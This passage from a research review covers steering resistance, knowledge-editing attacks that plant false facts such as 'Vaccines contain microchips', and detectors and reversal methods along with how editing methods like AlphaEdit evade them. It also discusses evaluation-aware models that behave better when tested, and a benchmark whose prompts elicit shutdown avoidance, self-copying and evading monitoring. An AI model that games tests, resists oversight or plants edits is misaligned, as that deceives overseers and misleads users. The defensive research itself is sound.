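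The adaptive tests covered only changes to the prompt. Shah and colleagues note that attacks using the model's gradients might succeed, and that they do not know how the defence holds up under further fine-tuning. They did find that activation steering can undo it. They computed one direction per layer by averaging the difference between the ACT model's activations and the original model's at the shared tokens. Subtracting these directions from the Qwen3-8B ACT model's activations at a steering strength of 10 made it comply with most jailbreaks. The effect was also clear on Qwen3-1.7B but only partial on the other three models. Anyone with the weights of both the original and the defended model could compute the same directions.

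## Planted facts: detecting knowledge edits in place of resisting them

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 describe no method for training a language model to resist knowledge edits, the small weight changes that plant a single fact. Researchers have instead built classifiers that detect edits and methods that undo them. Both work well against ROME, the editing method researchers have studied most, and less reliably against others. In one set of tests on single edits, the best reversal rates ranged from 55% to 95% across models and editing methods.

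### How an edit changes one fact

Each layer of a language model contains a small network whose last weight matrix, W, works roughly like a lookup table. When the model reads "the Eiffel Tower", the layer computes a vector k that stands for the subject. Multiplying W by k gives a vector that carries information about the subject, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. ROME finds a vector t that would make the model give the answer the editor wants, then changes W so that k produces t. In simplified form, the new matrix is

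W′ = W + (t − Wk)kᵀ/(k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly t. For any other input x, the output changes by only a fraction, (k·x)/(k·k), of the change in the output for k. If that fraction is 0.02 for questions about Big Ben, their outputs change by 2% of that amount.

MEMIT extends this approach to many facts at once. Meta-learned methods, such as MEND and MALMEN, train a second network to predict the weight change. All of these methods run quickly. Youssef and colleagues cite a test in which editing ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter Llama model took almost 170 seconds with MEMIT and less than seven with MEND, not counting the time to train MEND's second network.

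### What an attacker can plant

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted false statements in five open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", contradicted common knowledge. Others, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", used rare technical terms. The researchers then asked about each statement directly, in a rephrased question, and through a simple implication, such as by asking what immunizations contain.

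They compared ROME with fine-tuning one layer and with in-context editing, which puts the false statement in the prompt and changes no weights. The table shows how often the models gave the planted answer, averaged over the five models. The first figure in each cell is for common knowledge and the second for technical facts.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded question | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
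| ROME | 74% / 65% | 49% / 48% | 50% / 16% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 60% / 51% | 45% / 37% | 49% / 32% |
| In-context editing | 92% / 89% | 77% / 83% | 85% / 53% |

Before editing, no model gave the planted answers more than 12% of the time on any kind of question. After ROME's technical edits, the models often repeated the planted claim but seldom applied it. Results also varied by model. On direct questions about common knowledge, ROME succeeded 90% of the time with Llama 3 8B and 45% with Alpaca.

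Planting a false fact in Llama 3 8B with ROME hardly changed its general test scores. The average score fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on a set of general knowledge questions. Edits that corrected mistakes lowered the BoolQ score slightly more, to 59.9%, so a small drop doesn't show that an edit was malicious. An edit that changes a single fact should have little effect on these scores. Even if one question in a 1,000-question test asked about that fact, the score would change by only 0.1 percentage points.

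The reasoning results are weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues report that the unedited model scored 99.6% on GSM8K, whereas Qi and colleagues measured 74.4% for Llama 3 8B. A test that nearly every answer passes may not detect mild damage.

A more specific test can expose some edits. After Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant one sentence with a gender stereotype in Llama 3 8B, a standard bias test showed that the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. A planted false claim about vaccines would not show up unless someone asked the model about vaccines. Its effects could still spread, and *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) considers an attacker who wants a planted fact to distort later steps of the model's reasoning.

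### Why sample edits make poor training data

In principle, a developer could apply thousands of sample edits during training and teach the model to keep its original answers. In a 2025 position paper, Youssef and colleagues called for research on models that resist tampering, but the countermeasures they reviewed only detected edits or reversed those made through the prompt. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) lists several newer ways to undo a weight edit but none that prevents one. The review is short and mainly about recovery, so it may have missed such a defence.

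Knowledge edits are hard to resist partly because the attacker changes the weights that would hold the resistance. Under activation steering, the trained weights stay in place and can counteract the vector. The formula above for a knowledge edit works for any W, including weights trained to resist edits, because the attacker can compute Wk on the defended model and add the difference between it and t. Other layers would have to provide the resistance by rejecting the planted vector while accepting true facts that arrive in the same form.

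TAR faces a similar problem with retraining, and its resistance was limited. Abliteration is a closer comparison because, like a knowledge edit, it changes a weight matrix by the product of one column and one row. SEAM gave little protection against abliteration.

The number of possible edits is another obstacle. CounterFact, a standard dataset of false statements for testing edits, has 21,919 records and 749 different answers. Pairing every record with every other answer would give about 16 million edits, many of them absurd, and the dataset covers only a tiny part of what a model knows. Refusal training has an easier target because one behaviour is right for every harmful request. Factual questions have different right answers, so resistance learned on sampled facts might not carry over to others. These obstacles suggest that resistance would be difficult to train, but an experiment could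 show otherwise.

### Classifiers trained on edited facts

Among detection methods, the closest to training on negative examples is a classifier that learns from edited and unedited facts. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes one for two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The classifier learns to label facts as edited or unedited, but the language model is not trained to give the unedited answer, or trained at all.

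The researchers attempted 1,000 edits for each combination of model, editing method and dataset, and kept those that also worked on a reworded prompt. The classifier, which combined many small decision trees, received the model's last-layer activations at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. A training set of 63 edited and 63 unedited facts was enough.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of edits the classifier caught with the share of its detections that were correct. The first score in each cell is for zsRE, a question-and-answer dataset, and the second is for CounterFact. On the unedited models, the classifier scored between 46% and 50%, about the same as guessing.

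| Model and editing method | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, ROME | 98.0% / 90.7% | 82.7% / 89.6% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 88.7% / 77.9% | 73.4% / 76.8% |
| GPT-J, MEND | 81.4% / 59.4% | not tested |
| GPT-J, MALMEN | 76.0% / 62.0% | 63.7% / 25.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.6% / 92.7% | 84.5% / 90.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 74.2% / 74.5% | 70.4% / 72.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 72.5% / 53.6% | not tested |
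| GPT-2 XL, MALMEN | 70.4% / 67.7% | 62.1% / 6.8% |

ROME edits are easy to detect because they make the model unusually confident of the planted answer. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, and MALMEN changes confidence only slightly. When the classifier was trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact, its F1 score for MALMEN edits fell to 6.8%, and it missed nearly all of them. Like the steering detectors, it had learned to recognise particular kinds of edit.

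The tests in the last column also used instruction-tuned versions of the two models, which the classifier had not seen. Switching to these versions made little difference by itself, so a defender can edit their own copy of a base model, train the classifier on it, and check someone else's version.

False alarms are a larger problem in practice than these scores suggest. In the best case, ROME on GPT-J, the classifier caught 97.4% of edits, and 98.6% of its alarms were correct. If the test had equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, it would raise about 14 false alarms for every real edit in a model where one fact in 1,000 had been edited. The user also has to know the attacker's editing method and guess which facts to check. *Has this Fact been Edited?* doesn't test edits that an attacker has tuned to look normal to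 the classifier.

### Telling harmful edits from benign ones

Knowing that someone has edited a fact doesn't show whether the edit was a correction or an attack. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to sort facts into six groups: unedited, updated, and four kinds of harmful edit (misinformation, bias, offensive content and harmful advice). They used four language models and three editing methods. The average F1 score was 0.745, and even the best classifier made errors in 13.8% of cases.

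Unedited facts were the hardest group to identify, and updates were the easiest. The dataset may explain part of this. The harmful examples came mostly from collections of harmful text and the updates from zsRE, so a question's wording reveals much about which group it belongs to. A classifier that saw only the question and the model's answer scored between 0.72 and 0.82, close to classifiers that also used the model's activations or probabilities. It could have earned much of that score by recognising harmful content, without detecting any edit.

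### Tracing an edit from the weights

The classifiers need a list of suspect facts. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, worked from the edited weights alone. (Anyone with the original weights can compare the two versions or go back to the original, so these methods matter most when the original is missing.)

To trace edits, they made 600 edited versions of one weight matrix and inserted them into the model one at a time. They gave the model the same meaningless input for every version and trained one of its layers until the model produced the planted answer. The trained model could then recover the planted answer, such as "London", from matrices it had not seen, but not the subject of the fact. A separate classifier for the kind of fact, such as a birthplace or an employer, was right only 27% of the time on Llama 3 8B when choosing among 30 kinds.

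For reversal, they split the edited matrix into simple components, ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the size of a component, and each u and v is a vector of length 1. A ROME edit has to be strong to override the old fact, so it tends to dominate the largest components. Deleting the largest few removes most of the edit and leaves the rest of the matrix intact. This needs no training and no knowledge of what the attacker planted.

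The table gives the results for ROME. An answer counts as restored if the model's next token matches the one it gave before the edit.

| Model | Planted answer traced, familiar / new kinds of fact | Original answer restored | Planted answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% / 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% / 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% / 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
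| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% / 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing a planted answer was easier than restoring the old one. On Llama 3 8B, deleting 15 components caused no visible loss on six general tests.

The results depend heavily on the editing method. With MEMIT, the best restoration rates were 55% on Qwen2.5-7B and 75% on Mistral 7B. With AlphaEdit, a newer method that shapes its changes to avoid disturbing other knowledge, tracing found the planted answer less than 3% of the time. Reversal still restored 81% of original answers on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama 3 8B, but only after deleting 475 and 2,162 components, respectively. Youssef and colleagues chose how many components to delete by trying many values and checking the results against the original answers, which a defender wouldn't have. An attacker could defeat tracing just by using AlphaEdit, which is already published and wasn't designed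 to evade detection.

### Recovering the old fact through the prompt

Baser and colleagues recovered old facts without changing the model's weights. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, placed before each question, to restore the original answers to 1,000 edited facts. On 1,000 others, the prefix restored the model's original top prediction 80% of the time, averaged over three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The rate was still about 79% when they trained the prefix on one editing method and tested it on others. A prefix made of ordinary text, which works through a normal chat interface, restored the original prediction 49% of the time.

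These edits had evidently suppressed the old facts without erasing them. This is mildly encouraging for training resistance, because the edited model can still produce the answer that a negative example would require. However, the prefix raised factual accuracy in unedited models from 36% to 55% on average, so some of the recovery may come from a general improvement in accuracy. Training the prefix also required the unedited model and a list of edited facts with their original answers, and someone who downloads a suspect model may have neither.

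## Resisting attackers while still obeying the developer

The same kind of weight change can plant a false fact or correct an error. Developers also steer and retrain their own models to test them and fix faults. Negative examples don't record who made the edit, so a model that learns to resist an attacker's edits may also resist the developer's.

Two designs aim to preserve the developer's control. KL-then-steer, from 2024, trains a model so that steering has little effect on ordinary requests but still works on jailbreaks. Its original evaluation did not include hostile steering. Mancelle-3B, from November 2026, gives the developer a separate input that text cannot alter. It resisted prompt attacks well, but an attacker who could change its activations weakened the developer's steering about as much as in ordinary models.

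### Why developers need edits to work

Resistance would be a useful safeguard against anyone with access to a model's internals, because steering and retraining can both undo safety training cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

The main argument against resistance concerns safety testing. Some models can recognize a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did. Testers can respond by steering the model to act as if the situation were real.

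In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) steered a model they had trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its code mainly during evaluations. Steering made the model write code during evaluations as it did in deployment. They computed the steering vector on the model before this training, so the vector still worked afterward.

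Developers already steer their own models when testing them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic steered it with sparse autoencoder features and with contrasting descriptions of a scenario as real or fictional, according to *Tim Hua's Shortform*. Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes similar tests, including steering to suppress the model's awareness that its work is being graded.

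These tests are hard to interpret even when the steering works. According to the Opus 4.6 card, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing the suspicion would weaken a safeguard that also operates in real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) adds that a vector meant to reduce evaluation awareness may overlap with the activations that control refusal and change them directly.

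Training on negative examples could also cause a less visible problem. A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. If its developer has trained it to give its unsteered answer whatever vector is active, it would still behave well when steered. The tester would see no difference and might conclude that evaluation awareness didn't affect its behaviour.

Developers have also planned to steer models in everyday use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it announced that it would make the model less effective at some work on building advanced AI. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the methods included steering vectors and small fine-tuned additions, and users would not have been told. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism and now visibly switches such requests to a weaker model. This suggests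 that users and developers can disagree about which edits are harmful.

### Signs that steering is getting harder

Models may become harder to steer even if nobody trains them to resist. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 post, describes a range of strengths at which steering works without breaking the model. If that range disappears, steering is no longer useful for testing. The post cites Llama-3.3-70B's occasional recoveries from steering as an early sign.

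It also reports a small experiment on Google's Gemma 3 models, which were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon, and the vector pushed the models towards "owl". Five simple programming questions tested whether the models still worked. The smaller models gave the wrong answer and could still program, but the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". On two more questions, tried on the three smallest models, the range of vector strengths that changed the answer without breaking the model also narrowed as the models got larger.

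This is weak evidence of a general trend. The author used the simplest kind of steering and suspects that steering a model toward one specific false fact is unusually hard, because larger models may store well-known facts more redundantly. A belief about whether a conversation is a test may be easier to shift. In the comments, one reader suggested steering at more layers, and another reported no clear limit with a different, gradient-based method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters. The author replied that safety testing would then depend on finding new steering methods as fast as the old ones stopped working on larger models.

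JacoDuToit's training deliberately raised the lower edge of this window. But the 7B model also gave fewer broken answers under the strongest steering after training, so the window may have shifted to higher steering strengths without closing. If so, both testers and attackers could steer harder to compensate.

### Authorised and unauthorised steerability

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes two kinds of steerability that a developer wants to separate. Authorised steerability is how reliably a model's builders and users can get the behaviour they intend. Unauthorised steerability is how easily attackers can get behaviour that the builders have disallowed. Steering here includes prompting, retraining and changing activations. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that the model stops when told to, while security requires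 low unauthorised steerability.

Hoscilowicz measured how much short additions to the prompt could change the behavior of six versions of Qwen3. The test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 scenarios that tempt a model to use strategies such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or evading monitoring. One addition told the model to put finishing its task first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed any of the unwanted strategies.

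| Qwen3 version | Unwanted strategy, told to preserve itself | Unwanted strategy, told to accept overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The versions trained to follow instructions moved furthest in both directions. Hoscilowicz takes this as evidence that more capable models aren't necessarily harder to control, and notes that the larger tuned models misbehaved less when told to accept overrides. That last comparison is weak because the percentages are consistent with 71 scored answers for each tuned model, so the difference between 4.2% and 2.8% is a single answer.

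The experiment shows the dilemma but doesn't measure how well a model separates the two kinds of control, because both instructions came from the same person and went in the same place in the prompt. If the first instruction came from an attacker, a model that obeyed only its developer would ignore it, and the gap between the columns would be small. The gap would also be small for a model that ignored everyone. A better test would send the same instruction through a developer's channel and an attacker's, and compare the results.

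### KL-then-steer: separating by request

KL-then-steer is the method that Stickland and colleagues used to keep safety steering from degrading ordinary answers. Its training objective is

minimise over θ: E[KL(p_θ,v(· | x) ‖ p₀(· | x))], with v drawn from V

Here x is an ordinary request, V is a set of steering vectors, p_θ,v gives the next-token probabilities of the model being trained when it is steered with a vector v from V, and p₀ gives those of the original model without steering.

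The vectors in V came from sentences about unpleasant concepts, such as crime, contrasted with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. Stickland and colleagues kept only the concepts whose vectors, in early tests, had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. They trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B on 200,000 conversations, leaving 12.5% of the batches unsteered. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

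Their headline result is a 44% cut in successful jailbreaks for a 1.5% loss on MT-Bench, the conversation test. They credit the cut to a combination of KL-then-steer and a separate round of safety training with DPO. Their detailed results, with steering towards caution, are less impressive:

| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 6.53 |
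| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 6.05 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| DPO only | 0 | 14.3% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0.125 | 13.5% | 6.30 |

No row in the table shows a 44% cut in jailbreaks. The 1.5% loss in helpfulness is for KL-then-steer alone, which cut jailbreaks by 13%. Combining it with DPO cut jailbreaks by about a third, with a 3.5% loss in helpfulness, and DPO alone accounts for most of that cut. A version with a much smaller DPO adapter lowered the jailbreak rate to 10.6%, a 48% cut, but its MT-Bench score was 6.10.

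Stickland and colleagues also tried steering only the requests that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as suspicious. It flagged none of the MT-Bench questions and 70% of the harmful ones. Steering selectively restored the trained model's MT-Bench score to 6.63, but the jailbreak rate rose from 17.7% to 19.2%.

Training the model to disregard steering on ordinary requests did not stop the developer from later using steering to correct a fault that the training had not targeted. This is the better evidence that the developer keeps control. Llama 2 tends to agree with an answer that the user suggests. With a new steering vector against this habit, applied at a strength of 1, the trained model chose the user's suggestion 35% of the time, down from 68%, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 41%. Its MT-Bench score hardly changed. The same vector helped the original model somewhat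 less.

However, after KL-then-steer training, a steering vector's effect depends on the type of request, not on who applies the vector. The developer's steering still works on jailbreaks because the training prompts looked nothing like them, and an attacker's vector might work on jailbreaks for the same reason. Stickland and colleagues don't report whether vectors that encouraged harmful answers before training still did so afterwards, and they describe the technique as neutral about which behaviour a developer promotes.

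A developer could add negative examples that pair harmful requests with vectors pointing away from refusal, and leave vectors pointing towards refusal out of training. The model would then resist attacks and still accept the developer's corrections, as long as the developer only wanted more caution. But Nguyen and colleagues steered models away from refusal to stop them turning down harmless requests, and resistance in that direction would have blocked this correction too.

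### Mancelle-3B: a separate channel for control

In an ordinary model, the developer's instructions and the attacker's text arrive through the same input. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the weakness with a model trained on a mixture of sources f, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Its prediction for the next token x_t is

p(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_f p(x_t | x_<t, f)·p(f | x_<t)

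The last factor is the model's estimate of the source, given the text so far. Whoever writes the text controls that estimate, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can shift the whole answer. If the developer supplies f through a separate input, the model no longer has to infer it, and this factor disappears.

Mancelle-3B applies this idea from the start of training, with a much richer f. Castillo and colleagues ran a sparse autoencoder over the training text to find which features were active in each 128-token segment. They filtered and grouped these features into 844 units with readable descriptions. A positive feature token means that the next segment contains a particular unit, and a negative one means that it doesn't. (These negative tokens are unrelated to negative examples, since no edit is involved.) Each segment gets 1 to 48 positive tokens and up to 48 negative ones.

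A separate network, the encoder, processes the feature tokens. The decoder, which writes the text, reads the encoder's output at every layer, but the text cannot change that output. To make the decoder rely on the encoder, the researchers cut the training documents at 15% of segment boundaries and swapped the continuations. After a cut, the earlier text predicts the new continuation poorly, while the feature tokens still describe it correctly. The negative tokens at these points list features of the original continuation.

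The training loss has two parts:

L = −(1/N)·Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, f) + 0.1·L_features

One training loss is the usual next-token loss over N tokens, with the features f as an extra input. Another trains the decoder to predict which features the next segment will contain. When nobody is steering, the model uses these predictions as its own feature tokens, so a carefully written prompt might indirectly influence the control channel by changing the predictions. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but expect that an attacker would need access to the weights to exploit it.

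### Attacks through the prompt

To test the channel, Castillo and colleagues steered each model towards a concept, such as electrical circuits, and let an attacker add text or vectors to the prompt to remove the concept from the answer. A language model scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The tests covered 50 concepts and three main attacks. In the first, a language model proposed up to eight wordings and kept those that worked best. In the second, the researchers trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In the third, they added a soft prompt, made of four vectors in place of words, and adjusted the vectors using the model's gradients.

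| Model and steering method | Concept score kept, proposed wordings | Concepts lost, trained attacker | Concept score kept, soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control channel | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Pythia 2.8B, trained to follow steering instructions | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in the prompt | 26% | 37 of 39 | 45% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in the prompt | 19% | 36 of 38 | 34% |

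The Pythia model is the most useful comparison because it was trained on the same steered conversations as Mancelle-3B but had no separate channel. It started with a higher concept score, 1.66 against 1.33, and was still ahead after the attack with proposed wordings. After the soft prompt attack, however, Pythia scored 0.56 and Mancelle-3B scored 1.06. Training on steered conversations therefore explains some of the resistance to ordinary text, but not the resistance to an attacker who uses gradients. A smaller Mancelle also finished well ahead of models trained on the same data without the channel.

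The soft-prompt result depends on restricting the attacker. Each token in Mancelle-3B selects 15 vectors, one that enters the first layer and 14 that enter deeper layers. In the main test, the attacker could choose the first vector freely but had to derive the rest from it. When the attacker could choose all 15 freely, Mancelle-3B kept only 28% of its concept score. Castillo and colleagues consider the restricted test fairer because the other models have no deeper inputs. It is fairer for comparing models, but an attacker with the weights would choose all 15 vectors freely.

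Mancelle-3B also writes less fluently than the Qwen and SmolLM models, which had far more training. It scores 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the Pythia model. None of the tests involved refusing harmful requests. They show that a model can keep to a developer's chosen topic despite hostile text, but the results might be different for a safety rule.

### Attacks on the activations

Castillo and colleagues then gave the attacker access to the activations. For each concept, they computed a direction on the attacked model as a difference of averages and subtracted it about three-quarters of the way through the network. Because a strong enough attack ruins any model, they report the largest share of the concept score that the attack removed while the answer kept at least 80% of its original fluency.

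The attack removed 39% of Mancelle-3B's concept score. On the three comparison models, it removed 51% to 65% when the developer had also steered with a difference of averages, and 10% to 43% when the developer had used another ordinary method. With the direction computed a second way, the attack removed 15% from Mancelle-3B and between 7% and 46% from the others. Mancelle-3B shows no clear advantage, though the uncertainty is large (the 39% could be anywhere from 17% to 46%). Qwen2.5-3B with an instruction in its prompt lost only 11% to this attack, although it had lost nearly everything to hostile text.

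The design explains this result. One-way attention stops text from changing the encoder, but the decoder still has to add what it reads from the encoder to its own activations, so an attacker can subtract a vector from those activations without changing the encoder.

An attacker running the model could even more simply fill in the feature tokens. Castillo and colleagues have released Mancelle-3B's weights, and they found that reversing a steering signal effectively suppresses its concept. The control channel gives a developer special authority only while software outside the attacker's control decides who may write to it.

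### What open release takes away

On a provider's own servers, that software can check who sent a request. It can let an engineer attach a steering vector while limiting customers to sending text, so the model doesn't have to recognise either of them. Hoscilowicz concludes that withholding the weights in this way is currently the only widely deployed way to keep a model easy to steer for authorised people and hard to steer for anyone else. It doesn't prevent attacks through the prompt.

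Releasing the model removes the check, because anyone who downloads it has the same access as its developer. Asking the model to judge who is authorised is a poor substitute when it can judge only from text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A developer could instead train a model to accept edits only alongside a secret marker. The marker would help only if the model resisted edits without it, and the retests of existing defences give little reason to expect that.

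Hoscilowicz reviews three ways to protect a released model without identifying anyone. The first is to remove the dangerous knowledge so that an attacker has nothing to recover. Filtering the training data has the same aim. The second is to distribute the model in encrypted form, so that people can run it but not edit it. Computing on encrypted weights is possible but far too slow for large models. The third is to release weights that break when someone retrains them, as SEAM does. Hoscilowicz regards this as a deterrent at best.

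Developers of open-weight models already plan for safeguards to fail. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a fully open family of multilingual models, acknowledges that later training can undo any guardrails built in during pretraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning. Partial resistance can make that test misleading. If a defence stops the evaluators' short attack but not a longer one, the evaluators will underestimate what an attacker could do with the model.

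Whether resistance to steering is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on how the developer releases the model. Outsiders normally can't reach a closed model's activations, so resistance mainly protects against theft, while interfering with the developer's own safety tests. Resistance is more useful in an open-weight model. The developer can't correct copies that other people have downloaded, so it loses less by making the model resistant, and much of the burden falls on users who want to adapt the model.

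A developer could run its safety tests on an unprotected copy and add the resistance just before release. The released model would then differ slightly from the tested one, and the difference can matter. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's detection training, for example, weakened a model's refusals even without steering. The developer would have to test again on the protected model, where it couldn't rely on steering.
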